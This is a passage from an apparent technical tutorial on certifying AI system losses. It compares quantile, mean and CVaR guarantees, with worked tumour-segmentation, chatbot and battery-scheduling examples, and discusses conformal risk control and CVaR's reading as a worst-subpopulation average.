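The weakness matters more when an engineer uses the quantile to choose between systems. Suppose she is comparing two prompts for a chatbot and wants a 95% quantile of at most 0.05. With the first prompt, the loss is 0.1 in 6% of conversations and 0 in the rest. With the second, it is 1 in 4.9% of conversations and 0 in the rest. The first fails because its quantile is 0.1, while the second passes with a quantile of 0. She would have to reject the first prompt, whose mean loss is 0.006, and deploy the second, whose mean loss is 0.049.

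If only a single λ is adjusted, and raising it never increases the loss on any case, then choosing a more cautious setting can't replace many mild failures with a smaller number of severe ones. The risk arises when the candidates can't be ordered this way, as with different prompts or different versions of a model.

Choosing by the quantile need not make the tail worse. Snell and colleagues chose a confidence cut-off for a network that labels the objects in photographs, with a loss that counts both missed objects and wrong labels. The cut-off with the lowest bound on the mean gave bounds of 0.088 on the mean, 0.203 on the quantile and 0.472 on the CVaR. Choosing the cut-off for the quantile instead lowered the quantile bound to 0.179 and raised the mean bound to 0.101, but the CVaR bound also fell slightly, to 0.460. Adjusting a single cut-off on a single network may leave little room to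 improve the quantile by making the tail worse.

A quantile limit also lets developers choose which failures to fix. Suppose a chatbot gives rude answers in 4% of conversations and dangerous instructions in another 4%, and both have losses above α. To meet a 95% quantile limit of α, the developer has to eliminate failures of either kind in 3% of conversations. If rude answers are easier to fix, the easiest way to comply is to remove three quarters of them and leave the dangerous instructions at 4%. Making a dangerous answer less dangerous doesn't help meet the limit unless its loss falls to α or below.

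*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) shows how this incentive affects an investor who must keep her final wealth above a floor with a given probability, such as 99%. This is a quantile limit on her losses with β = 0.99. Under her best strategy, she ends above the floor in good market conditions and insures herself so that she ends exactly at it in intermediate ones. She leaves the worst conditions, with a total probability of exactly 1%, uninsured because they are the most expensive to insure against. She pays for the intermediate protection, so in the worst conditions she ends up poorer than she would have been without the limit.

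In their numerical example, the investor starts with a wealth of 1 and has a floor of 0.9. The parameters imply that without a limit she would end below the floor about 28% of the time. The limit reduces this to 1%, but in that worst 1% she has about 11% less than she would have had without it. With the limit, her final wealth in those cases is at most 0.40, rather than at most 0.45, and she never ends between 0.40 and 0.9.

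Basak and Shapiro attribute the problem to limiting the probability of a loss but not its size. When they instead limit the expected shortfall below the floor, the investor has more in the worst conditions than she would without a limit. The severity of the problem depends on their market model, though. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) add sudden price jumps and find that the investor moves towards insuring against losses in all conditions, which lessens the problem.

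Only part of this argument carries over to AI systems. A quantile limit likewise gives a developer no incentive to reduce losses beyond α. But the investor neglects the worst conditions because insurance against them costs the most, and severe AI failures aren't always the most expensive to prevent. A developer might find it easier to block requests for bomb-making instructions than to make a chatbot polite. The quantile limit would then not make severe losses worse, but only because the failures that cause them happened to be easier to prevent.

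### When components are combined

A quantile guarantee can also hold for each part of a system but fail for the whole. Suppose one component of a medical assistant reads a prescription and another calculates the dose. Each makes a severe error, with a loss of 1, in 4% of uses and otherwise has a loss of 0, and the errors are independent. Both components have a 95% quantile of 0, so both meet any limit on that quantile. But the assistant gets both steps right in only 0.96² = 92.16% of uses and fails in the other 7.84%. Because that is more than 5%, its 95% quantile is 1.

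The quantile therefore lacks subadditivity, the property that the risk of a sum of losses never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. If X and Y are the losses of the two components, X + Y is 0 in 92.16% of uses, 1 in 7.68% and 2 in 0.16%. The 95% quantile of X + Y is therefore 1, although the 95% quantiles of X and Y are both 0.

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that every measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four "coherent". One is subadditivity. The others are that larger losses never mean lower risk, that doubling every loss doubles the risk, and that adding a fixed amount to every loss raises the risk by that amount. The quantile has all of these except subadditivity.

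Loans show the same effect on a larger scale. *Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution*, another finance text, points out that a single loan with a default probability below 1% has a 99% loss quantile of zero. But a large enough pool of such loans almost certainly contains some defaults. If 100 independent loans each have a 0.9% default probability, the chance of at least one default is about 60%. The pool may still be the safer investment for a bank, because each default costs only a small part of the total. An AI pipeline lacks this protection if one faulty step can ruin the whole output. In that case, ten independent components, each with the medical assistant's 4% error rate, would produce a severe failure in about 34% of uses.

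Expected losses, unlike quantiles, always add when components are combined. The assistant's components each have a mean loss of 0.04, so their combined failure rate could be up to 8%. CVaR is also subadditive, as the next section explains.

An engineer can still combine quantile guarantees if she adds up both the loss bounds and the shares of uses that may exceed them. If two components each have a loss of at most 0.05 in 95% of uses, their total loss is at most 0.1 in at least 90% of uses, whether or not their errors are independent. To guarantee a bound on the whole system's loss in 95% of uses, she would need each component's bound to hold in 97.5% of uses with two components, or 99.5% with ten. Components with a 4% error rate would fail both requirements.

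The objection is much weaker if the engineer measures the loss of the finished system, because the calibration data then include the components' combined errors. It matters most when different companies supply the components, each with its own certificate, and nobody tests the whole system. It doesn't apply to quantiles above the median when the losses are jointly normal, because those quantiles are subadditive. Subadditivity fails in these examples because the losses are usually zero and occasionally very large, as we should expect with rare severe failures.

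### What the advantages of quantiles are worth

Banks and their regulators long preferred the quantile despite this defect. *Sub-additivity re-examined: The case for Value-at-Risk* (Daníelsson et al., first circulated in 2005) attributes this mainly to practical advantages. The quantile needs less data than measures such as CVaR, is sometimes easier to calculate, and is easier to check against later results. With β = 0.95, for example, an operator can count how often the loss exceeded α in 1,000 uses and compare the count with the permitted average of 50. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, nevertheless replaced the quantile with CVaR in its rules for market risk.

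A quantile guarantee probably appeals to everyday users of an AI system mainly because it is a plain statement about most cases. A hospital can tell its radiologists that on at least 95% of scans, the model misses no more than 5% of the tumour. It couldn't conclude this from a certified mean loss of 0.02, which allows the model to miss more than 5% of the tumour on almost 40% of scans. The guarantee helps the hospital plan routine work, but it doesn't identify the scans on which the model misses more. A radiologist who wants to catch the severe failures among those scans still has to check every scan, unless she has another way to tell which are unreliable.

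Bounding the quantile directly also gives a much tighter result than deriving the bound from the mean. In another part of their experiment on photographs, Snell and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.097 on the mean. Applying Markov's inequality to this gave a bound of 0.968 on the 90% quantile, which is almost useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. A direct method that uses the sorted losses gave 0.166, close to the 0.132 they measured on test data.

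Another advantage of a quantile guarantee is that the engineer doesn't need to know the maximum loss. In the previous section, certifying a mean harm of $1,000 per use under a cap of $1 billion required at least 999,999 calibration cases. Certifying that harm stays at or below $1,000 in 95% of uses requires at least 19, with no cap. The method of Snell and colleagues helps explain the difference. However many losses they observe, a small share of future cases could be worse than all of them, so they assign that share the maximum possible loss. If the maximum is infinite, their bound on the mean is infinite too. Their bound on the quantile stays finite as long as the share is smaller than 1−β, because the quantile ignores the cases in it. The certificate therefore doesn't limit how severe a catastrophe in the remaining 5% of uses could be.

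Quantiles are also insensitive to outliers, which helps when the calibration data contain mistakes. If a clerk records a harm of $1 billion instead of $10, the error dominates the sample mean, but the number of cases above α rises by at most one. The advantage is smaller for a loss between 0 and 1, where a single wrong entry can change the mean of 1,000 cases by at most 0.001. For rare severe failures, the insensitivity is a drawback, because a real catastrophe also adds at most one to the number of cases above α. With 1,000 scans and β = 0.95, the engineer could see 49 complete misses in her calibration data and still issue the certificate.

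The best reply to all these objections is to raise β. At β = 0.999, severe failures can make up at most 0.1% of cases, so pattern B fails and pattern D only just passes. But a higher β requires more calibration data. Even if no calibration case exceeds α, the engineer needs at least 1/(1−β) − 1 cases, which is 99 for β = 0.99 and 999 for β = 0.999. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the aviation target, she would need almost a billion. A high β can also make the system less useful, because she may have to choose a very cautious λ to bring a few difficult cases below α. She can partly avoid this by raising α to just below the level where failures become severe, so that the strict limit applies only to severe failures.

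Guaranteeing several quantiles constrains the tail more than guaranteeing one. Suppose a guarantee limits the loss to at most 0.05 in 95% of cases, at most 0.2 in 99% and at most 0.5 in 99.9%. Under the first limit alone, the mean loss can be as high as 0.0975, and the worst 5% of cases can average 1. Under all three limits, these maximums fall to 0.061 and 0.27, and complete failures, with a loss of 1, can occur in at most one case in a thousand.

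Snell and colleagues bound the whole distribution function at once, so they can certify many quantiles from the same data without adjusting the confidence for each one. For users who are unsure where the ordinary cases end, they also propose averaging the quantiles over a range such as 85% to 95%. The average depends less on one choice of β, but the worst 5% of cases still don't affect it.

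## Reading a CVaR guarantee as the average of the worst cases

CVaR averages the losses in the worst cases, which a quantile guarantee does not limit, so a complete failure among them raises CVaR more than a mild one does. *Expected Shortfall*, a finance paper whose title is another name for CVaR, describes the quantile as the minimum loss in the worst cases and CVaR as the expected loss in those cases.

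A CVaR limit reverses the engineer's choice between her two chatbot prompts. The quantile limit forced her to deploy the one that failed completely in 4.9% of conversations, but that prompt has a 95% CVaR of 0.98. The prompt with the mild failures has a 95% CVaR of 0.1, so it meets any CVaR limit that the other one meets.

### The formula, and why tied losses need it

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), introduced a way of calculating CVaR as the smallest value of a simple expression:

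CVaR = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)₊] / (1 − β) }

Here c is a cut-off that can be any number, and (L − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss L exceeds c, or 0 if L is below c.

When c is the quantile, every case in the tail has a loss of c plus some excess, and no other case has any excess. Dividing the expected excess by 1−β gives the average excess in the tail, and adding c gives the tail's average loss. If c is lower than the quantile, the expression also includes excess from some ordinary cases. If c is higher, it counts tail cases with losses below c as if their loss were c. Either change can raise the result but never lower it, so the minimum is the CVaR, the average of the worst cases, and setting c to the quantile attains it.

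Pattern B misses the whole tumour on 2% of scans and nothing on the rest. For a cut-off between 0 and 1, the expression is

c + 0.02 × (1 − c)/0.05 = 0.4 + 0.6c

This is smallest at c = 0, and cut-offs outside that range give higher values, so the CVaR is 0.4. Averaging the losses over the worst 5% of scans gives the same result, since that group consists of the 2% with complete misses, which have a loss of 1, and another 3% with perfect outlines, which have a loss of 0.

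The direct count gives B's CVaR of 0.4 only because it includes just 3 percentage points of the 98% of scans that have a loss of 0. Selecting scans by comparing their losses with B's 95% quantile, which is also 0, gives the wrong average because it includes either all the tied scans or none. The average of all losses at or above 0 covers every scan and is 0.02, while the average of losses strictly above 0 covers only the complete misses and is 1.

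In *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) call these two averages the lower and upper CVaR. They write the true CVaR as a weighted average of the quantile and the upper CVaR, weighting the quantile by the share of the tail that the tied cases fill. For B, that share is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.6, so the CVaR is again 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

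The two shortcuts err in opposite directions, one too low and the other too high. An engineer who used the lower average would compare 0.02 with a limit of 0.05 and approve B. If she used the upper average, she would get 1 for both B and pattern D, even though D's complete misses are twenty times rarer, so she could not tell from the result how often the failures happen.

Even without ties, the tail may contain a fraction of a case. For the ten scans from the first section and β = 0.75, the tail is the worst two and a half scans. It contains the scans with losses of 0.70 and 0.15, and half of the scan with a loss of 0.05, so the CVaR is (0.70 + 0.15 + 0.025)/2.5 = 0.35.

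An engineer can safely estimate CVaR from a sample by sorting the losses and averaging the required number of worst ones. With 1,000 scans from B, of which 20 are complete misses, the 50 largest losses average 20/50 = 0.4. The other 30 of those losses are all zero, so it doesn't matter which of the tied scans they come from. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) prove in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that this average approaches the true CVaR as the sample grows. The sample quantile can fail to converge. If a system fails completely in exactly 5% of cases, its sample 95% quantile keeps switching between 0 and 1 however much data the engineer collects, whereas the average of the worst 5% approaches 1.

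CVaR also rises gradually as a system gets worse. As B's rate of complete misses rises from 2% to 5%, its 95% quantile stays at 0, but its CVaR rises steadily from 0.4 to 1. Beyond 5%, the CVaR stays at 1 because the worst 5% of cases are already all complete misses.

### How often a severe failure can occur

If an engineer has certified a CVaR of at most α, the quantile is also at most α, as explained in the first section. The mean is at most α too, because the average over all cases can't exceed the average over the worst ones. A system with a loss of exactly α on every case reaches both limits.

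Severe failures face a much lower limit. Let t be the loss that counts as severe, and suppose that t is above α. If severe failures made up 1−β of cases or more, they would fill the whole tail and its average would be at least t, which the certificate forbids. They must therefore all fit inside the tail with room to spare. On the graph of the quantile function, the area under the tail is at most (1−β)α, and the severe failures occupy at least t · P(L ≥ t) of it. Hence

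P(L ≥ t) ≤ (1 − β)α/t

A system with a loss of t in exactly this share of cases and 0 in all others has a CVaR of α, so the bound can't be made smaller using the certificate alone. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, complete failures can occur in at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 1 in 400. Under the quantile certificate with the same β and α, they could occur in up to 1 case in 20.

Patterns A and D pass this certificate, each with a CVaR of 0.02. Pattern B fails with a CVaR of 0.4, and pattern C, which misses a fifth of the tumour on 10% of scans, fails with 0.2. Of the three test certificates, only CVaR rejects B, the pattern with the most frequent complete misses.

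The limit is tighter if the engineer also knows that the 95% quantile is at least 0.03. Every case in the tail then has a loss of at least 0.03, which leaves only 0.02 of the tail average for losses above that level. The highest possible rate of complete failures falls to 0.05 × 0.02/0.97, or about 1 in 970. A rate of 1 in 400 is possible only if every other case in the tail has zero loss, which few real systems would achieve.

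### What a stricter mean would achieve

An engineer could get the same limit on severe failures by certifying a mean loss of (1−β)α instead of a CVaR of α, because Markov's inequality then gives P(L ≥ t) ≤ (1−β)α/t. In the example, the engineer would certify a mean of 0.0025 instead of a CVaR of 0.05.

The stricter limit on the mean also implies the CVaR certificate. Setting c = 0 in the formula shows that CVaR is at most E[L]/(1−β) when losses are never negative, so a mean of at most 0.0025 keeps the 95% CVaR at or below 0.05. The reverse isn't true, because Pattern A has a CVaR of 0.02, well within the 0.05 limit, but its mean is also 0.02, eight times the stricter limit on the mean.

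The table gives the highest possible share of cases at or above each loss.

| Loss | 95% CVaR at most 0.05 | Mean at most 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or more | 100% | 12.5% |
| 0.05 or more | 100% | 5% |
| 0.1 or more | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The two certificates differ only for losses up to α, and CVaR is useful because of that difference. A tumour model that leaves a thin rim unmarked on every scan can't reach a mean loss of 0.0025 without marking a great deal of healthy tissue, even though the rim may not matter. The CVaR certificate allows the rim and still limits complete misses to 1 in 400. It has no such advantage for a system without routine small errors.

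For a yes-or-no loss, a CVaR guarantee has no advantage over a guarantee on the mean. If the loss is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, its mean is r and its CVaR is r/(1−β), capped at 1. Requiring the CVaR to be at most 0.05 at β = 0.95 therefore means requiring r to be at most 0.0025. An engineer who has already defined the severe event and chosen a yes-or-no loss for it might as well certify the mean.

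One advantage of using CVaR with a graded loss instead of an indicator is that the engineer doesn't have to decide where severity begins. One certificate limits misses of at least half the tumour to 0.5% of scans and complete misses to 0.25%, and a miss of 49% no longer counts as a success. But the certificate also allows trade-offs within the tail. Two scans on which the model misses half the tumour count as much as one on which it misses all of it, and the user may not consider them equally bad.

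The loss scale therefore matters as much as it does for the mean. In the chatbot example, the developer scored rude answers at 0.8 and dangerous instructions at 1. If 4% of the chatbot's answers are rude, its CVaR is at least 0.04 × 0.8/0.05 = 0.64, so the developer can't certify a lower value. A certificate at α = 0.65 would by itself permit dangerous instructions in up to 3.25% of conversations.

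### Failures much rarer than the tail

Patterns A and D have the same 95% CVaR, although A never fails badly and D misses the whole tumour on one scan in a thousand. D's tail covers 5% of scans, but complete misses make up only 0.1% of all scans, so 98% of the tail consists of perfect outlines. Each complete miss has a loss of 1, but the average loss over the tail is only 0.02. A CVaR certificate therefore has the same weakness as a certified mean, though to a lesser degree, because ordinary cases in the tail bring down the average.

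Raising β reduces the dilution. At β = 0.99, D's CVaR is 0.1, and at β = 0.999 it is 1, while A's stays at 0.02. But a failure that occurs once in a million uses would have a CVaR of 0.001 even at β = 0.999. An engineer therefore has to choose the tail level with a particular failure rate in mind, because even 99.9% can be too low for very rare failures.

With B = 1, she can choose the rate of complete failures she is willing to accept, then pick any β and α whose product (1−β)α equals it. For a rate of 1 in 400, she could take β = 0.95 with α = 0.05, or β = 0.99 with α = 0.25. At β = 0 the tail covers every case, so CVaR is the mean loss, which must be at most 0.0025. These certificates set the same limit on complete failures but differ in how tightly they limit errors in ordinary cases. The β = 0.99 certificate would allow a model that misses a quarter of the tumour on every scan, so a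 hospital would probably prefer β = 0.95.

Another option is mixed CVaR, a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels. With equal weights on β = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, pattern A scores 0.02 and pattern D about 0.37, so the mixture separates two systems that have the same 95% CVaR. Here the mixture adds weight to the extreme tail, but Sarykalin and colleagues recommend it as a way to reduce that weight when the tail losses are poorly estimated. They warn that CVaR can then do worse than the quantile on new data.

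### Adding up the losses of components

Unlike the quantile, CVaR is subadditive. In the medical assistant from the previous section, each component errs in 4% of uses and so has a 95% CVaR of 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. The worst 5% of uses for the total loss consist of the 0.16% in which both components err, with a loss of 2, and another 4.84% in which only one does, with a loss of 1. The CVaR of the total is

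(0.16 × 2 + 4.84 × 1)/5 = 1.032

This is below 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the two components always failed together, the total loss would be 2 in 4% of uses and its CVaR would be exactly 1.6.

The formula gives a short proof for any two losses X and Y. Let a and b be the cut-offs that attain the minimum for X and for Y, and use a + b as the cut-off for X + Y. The excess of the sum over a + b is never more than the two separate excesses added together, because if one loss is below its cut-off, it can only offset the other's excess. At this cut-off, the expression for X + Y is therefore at most the sum of the two CVaRs. The CVaR of X + Y is the minimum over all cut-offs, so it can't be higher. (The reading of CVaR as the worst average over any subpopulation, which the next section takes up, leads to the same result.)

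Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR has all four properties of a coherent risk measure, whatever the loss distribution. They also show that simply averaging the losses at or beyond the quantile can violate subadditivity when losses are tied. In the assistant example, this simple average is only 0.04 for each component but about 1.02 for the total.

Because CVaR is subadditive, a buyer who combines certified components can add their CVaR bounds without the higher β that quantile guarantees require. If two suppliers each certify a 95% CVaR of at most 0.025, the 95% CVaR of the total loss is at most 0.05, whether or not their errors are independent.

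The guarantee is useful only if the components are very reliable. For the assistant it gives a limit of 1.6, which is useless if the loss of the finished prescription can't exceed 1. With ten suppliers and a target of 0.05, each would have to certify a limit of 0.005, which restricts its complete failures to 1 in 4,000. The guarantee also applies only to the sum of the component losses. If the first component misplaces a decimal point, its own loss might be small, but the tenfold overdose could cause a loss far greater than the two components' losses combined. The engineer would then have to measure the loss of the whole system.

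### Certifying CVaR with conformal risk control

When the cut-off c is fixed, the expression in the formula is the mean of a transformed loss, so methods designed for means can handle CVaR. In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) use this to steer an image generator away from its worst outputs without retraining it. They solve the same kind of problem as for an average cost at each candidate cut-off, then search for the best cut-off. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion, tail costs improved and the average cost remained competitive. Their guarantees limit how far the outputs stray from the intended distribution, but don't certify that CVaR is below a chosen level.

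Angelopoulos and colleagues had asked in 2022 whether conformal risk control could be extended to CVaR. *Conformal Risk Training*, the 2025 paper that also fine-tuned the polyp model, gives a method with three steps:

1. Fix a cut-off c before looking at the calibration data.
2. Replace each loss L by c + (L − c)₊/(1−β), and transform the ceiling B in the same way.
3. Add the n transformed losses and the transformed ceiling, divide by n+1, and keep the least cautious setting at which the result is at most α.

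The last step is conformal risk control applied to the new losses. (The paper writes t for the cut-off and δ for the tail level, so its δ = 0.95 is β = 0.95 here and has nothing to do with the confidence parameter.)

The proof applies the theorem for means to the transformed losses. The theorem applies if the original losses are monotone in the setting, because the transformed loss never falls when the original loss rises and so the transformed losses are monotone too. The theorem limits their mean to α. CVaR is the minimum of this mean over all cut-offs, so it can't exceed the mean at the engineer's chosen cut-off c, and is therefore also at most α. A poor choice of c makes the test harder to pass, but the certificate remains true.

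The cut-off must not depend on the calibration data, because the proof must treat the next case exactly like the n calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Training* recommends trying cut-offs on separate data, such as the training set, and choosing the one that allows the least cautious setting.

Suppose that c = 0, β = 0.95 and B = 1, and that the engineer has 1,999 calibration cases. The transformation multiplies every loss by 20, and the ceiling becomes 20 as well. If the model fails completely in four cases and has no loss in the others, the corrected mean is

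(4 × 20 + 20)/2,000 = 0.05

This barely passes at α = 0.05. With five complete failures, the result is 0.06 and the setting fails. A setting with pattern B would have about 40 complete failures in a sample of this size and no realistic chance of passing. One with pattern D would have about two and pass roughly 95% of the time.

At c = 0 the method is equivalent to certifying a mean of 0.0025, so it loses CVaR's advantage over the stricter mean. Pattern A, with its loss of 0.02 on every scan, gets a corrected mean of about 0.41 and fails badly. At c = 0.02, A's losses no longer exceed the cut-off, and its corrected mean drops to about 0.03, which passes. But with the higher cut-off, if all other losses are at or below 0.02, the engineer can accept only two complete failures among the 1,999 cases instead of four. She should therefore choose c near the level of the routine errors she wants to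 tolerate, and well below α.

The method needs far more data than a quantile certificate. At c = 0, even a model with no losses needs at least B/((1−β)α) − 1 calibration cases, which is 399 in the example, compared with 19 for a 95% quantile certificate. With c = 0.02, the minimum rises to 653. When B = 1, (1−β)α is also the limit on the rate of complete failures, so certifying a rate of one in a million would take about a million cases, however the engineer divides the requirement between β and α.

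The guarantee is marginal, like that of conformal risk control for the mean. (Snell and colleagues bound CVaR in a different way and attach a confidence parameter, which makes their certificates harder to obtain.)

### The battery experiment

*Conformal Risk Training* tests the method on a large battery that an operator charges when electricity is cheap and discharges when it is expensive. A neural network predicts a day's 24 hourly prices, and an optimiser turns the predictions into a plan. The setting λ scales the plan from 0, which leaves the battery idle, to 1, which carries it out in full. A larger λ is therefore less cautious, unlike in the tumour example. The loss is the money spent on charging minus what is earned from discharging, so it is negative on a profitable day.

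Raising λ increases the loss on a day when the plan loses money and lowers it on a day when the plan makes money. Conformal risk control for the mean doesn't apply when losses move in different directions like this, but the transformed losses are monotone as long as c is at least 0. On a profitable day, the loss starts at 0 and falls as λ rises, so it never exceeds the cut-off c and the transformed loss stays at c.

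The data cover 2,189 days between 2011 and 2016 in PJM, an American electricity market. An earlier study had removed the days with the most extreme prices, but this one kept them because a limit on tail risk is meant for such days. A random fifth of the days served as the test set. The rest were split 65 to 35 between training and calibration, which left about 613 days for calibration. The table shows the average CVaR on the test days for ten networks trained with different random seeds.

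| Certified level α | β = 0.9 | β = 0.95 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

Every average is below its target, but the operator's objective was much lower at the stricter tail levels. This objective is profit minus penalties for rapid charging and for keeping the battery far from half full. At α = 2, its average value fell from 8.6 at β = 0.9 to 1.8 at β = 0.99.

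Much of that cost probably comes from the correction for the unknown next day. The experiment sets the ceiling at 100λ because no full plan had lost more than 100 on the training and validation days. With 613 calibration days, β = 0.99 and c = 0, the correction alone is 100λ/(0.01 × 614), or about 16λ. At α = 2, the operator could carry out at most about 12% of the plan, even if no calibration day had lost any money. Larger calibration sets brought the measured CVaR closer to the target and improved the objective, but the gains shrank as the sets grew.

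Including the CVaR calibration step in the network's fine-tuning recovered some of the lost profit. The objective improved by 7.2% to 22.6% on average, depending on α and β, compared with calibrating the original network. Fine-tuning for the objective alone and calibrating afterwards brought no improvement.

For β = 0.9 and 0.95, the cut-off chosen on the training data was 0 at the two lower targets and 0.1 at the highest. In most of these tests, the method therefore certified little more than a strict limit on the mean loss, with profitable days counted as zero. The cut-off was clearly positive only at β = 0.99, where it was between 0.8 and 4.1.

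*Conformal Risk Training* concludes that the results are not very sensitive to the cut-off c. One of its tests changes c by up to 50% in either direction, which provides no evidence when c is 0 because c stays at 0. The choice of c matters more in another test, which adds fixed amounts to it. At α = 2 and β = 0.9, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the objective from 8.6 to 6.8, and raising it to 2 lowers the objective to 0.7. The measured CVaR stayed below the target in both cases, as the theory predicts.

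The guarantee depends on two assumptions that this experiment can't fully test. The first is that future days will resemble those in the data. The test days are a random sample of the same six years, but a real operator would face later days, when prices may behave differently. (Chen and colleagues use the same formula to control CVaR as conditions change.) The second is that no loss will exceed 100λ. That ceiling is only the worst loss the data suggested, and a price spike larger than any in those years could cause a loss above it. The guarantee would then no longer cover the kind of day for which the operator wanted it.

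## Reading CVaR as the worst average over any subpopulation of a given size

The average loss over the worst 5% of cases is the highest average that any 5% of cases can have. A 95% CVaR certificate therefore limits the average loss of every group that makes up at least 5% of cases, such as the patients of one hospital or the users who write in one language, even if the engineer never thought of that group. Snell and colleagues credit Williamson and Menon (2019) with proposing CVaR as a fairness measure for this reason. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) connects the idea with the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

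### Why the worst group is the tail

Imagine multiplying the probability of each case by a weight w. The weights can't be negative, and they must average 1 so that the new probabilities still add up to 1. If no weight may exceed 1/(1−β), the highest mean loss that any weighting can produce is the CVaR:

CVaR = max over w of E[wL], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/(1−β) and E[w] = 1

Mathematicians call this the dual form. Suppose a weighting gives some weight to one case while a case with a higher loss is still below the cap. Moving weight to the higher-loss case raises the mean, so the weighting with the highest mean must fill the highest losses up to the cap before giving any weight to lower ones. Because the cap is 1/(1−β) per case, the weight runs out after the worst 1−β of cases. The mean is then the plain average over those cases, which is the CVaR. Curi, Levy and colleagues describe the same solution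 in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* as spreading all the probability evenly over the tail.

We can check this with the ten scans from the first section. Scans 1 to 10 have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.70. At β = 0.8 the cap is 5, so a scan's probability can rise from 0.1 to at most 0.5.

| Weights (all other scans get 0) | Mean loss |
|---|---|
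| 1 on every scan | 0.10 |
| 2.5 on scans 7 to 10 | 0.235 |
| 5 on scans 8 and 10 | 0.375 |
| 5 on scans 9 and 10 | 0.425 |

The last row is the CVaR from the first section, and none of the other 44 pairs of scans has a higher average. Putting all the weight on scan 10 would give 0.70, but this needs a weight of 10, which is above the cap. At β = 0.75 the cap is 4, so scans 9 and 10 each get a probability of 0.4 and scan 8 gets the remaining 0.2. The mean is then 0.35, the same as the average of the worst two and a half scans.

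Looking only at a group of mass q multiplies the probability of every case in the group by 1/q and sets all others to zero. This reweighting stays within the cap if q is at least 1−β. Conversely, every allowed weighting w describes a group if membership can be partly random. Admitting each case with probability (1−β)w produces a group of mass 1−β whose losses have the reweighted distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state this equivalence and describe CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of the given size.

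The dual form gives a second proof that CVaR is subadditive. Under any weighting it allows, the mean of X + Y is the mean of X plus the mean of Y, and neither of those two means can exceed the CVaR of its own variable. Under the weighting that is worst for X + Y, the mean of X + Y equals its CVaR, so the CVaR of X + Y is at most the CVaR of X plus the CVaR of Y.

### Limits for groups of different sizes

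Suppose an engineer has certified a CVaR of at most α. A group with a share q of the cases then averages at most α if q is at least 1−β. A smaller group can do worse. Adding other cases until the group reaches a share of 1−β gives a larger group that averages at most α. The added cases have losses of at least zero, so the small group can contribute at most (1−β)α to the overall mean loss. Its own average is therefore at most

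min(B, (1−β)α/q)

A system with this loss throughout the group and zero elsewhere satisfies the certificate, so the limit can't be lower. With β = 0.95 and α = 0.05, a group that makes up 1% of cases can have an average loss of 0.25, and one that makes up 0.25% can fail every time. If 1% of a chatbot's conversations are in Welsh, it can give dangerous answers in a quarter of them and still satisfy the certificate.

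For a certified mean, the same argument limits a group's average loss to α/q, because the group may account for the entire mean loss. A quantile guarantee allows any one group with a share of up to 1−β to fail every time. The table shows the highest average loss a group can have under each of the three test certificates.

| Group's share of cases | Mean at most 0.02 | 95% quantile at most 0.05 | 95% CVaR at most 0.05 |
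|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.145 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean certificate is the strictest for groups that make up more than 40% of cases. CVaR is the strictest for smaller groups, until they are so small that all three certificates allow them to fail every time. A mean of at most 0.0025, the stricter limit from the previous section, would protect groups of up to 5% as well as CVaR does, but a system with routine small errors could rarely meet it.

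An engineer who wants to protect particular groups can set 1−β to the smallest group's share of the population. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove in *DORO* that the worst group's average loss is then at most the CVaR. In an example from Li and colleagues, which uses data on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the goal is to protect patients aged 50 or over of every race. They would set 1−β to 5%, the share of the rarest such group. The certificate then also covers every other group of that size.

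This is useful because bad results may appear only when attributes are combined. In the warfarin data, a model's errors vary much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, too many to test one by one, but a single CVaR certificate covers every combination that is large enough. At β = 0.95, a combination must include at least 5% of the population to be covered, so the certificate can cover at most 20 of them.

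Li and colleagues also suggest that the engineer fix the highest average loss she would accept and find the smallest group size at which every group stays within that limit. They call this size a certificate of robustness. For a limit of 0.05, it is 2% for pattern D, which fails completely on 0.1% of scans. It is 40% both for pattern B, which misses the whole tumour on 2% of scans, and for pattern C, which misses a fifth of it on 10%. Since B and C get the same value, the engineer can't tell from the certificate whether a group's losses come from a few complete failures or from many mild ones.

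### Groups defined by outcomes and groups defined by inputs

CVaR averages the worst 5% of cases, ranked by outcome, and these cases may have nothing else in common. Consider two chatbots that both fail completely in 2% of uses. One fails at random, whatever the prompt. The other always fails on a fixed 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have pattern B, so they have the same mean, the same quantile and the same CVaR of 0.4.

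The chatbot with the fixed bad prompts never gives a good answer to people who need those prompts, and anyone who discovers one can trigger a failure at will. When failures are random, every group of prompts has a failure rate of 2%, and a user who asks again will probably get a good answer.

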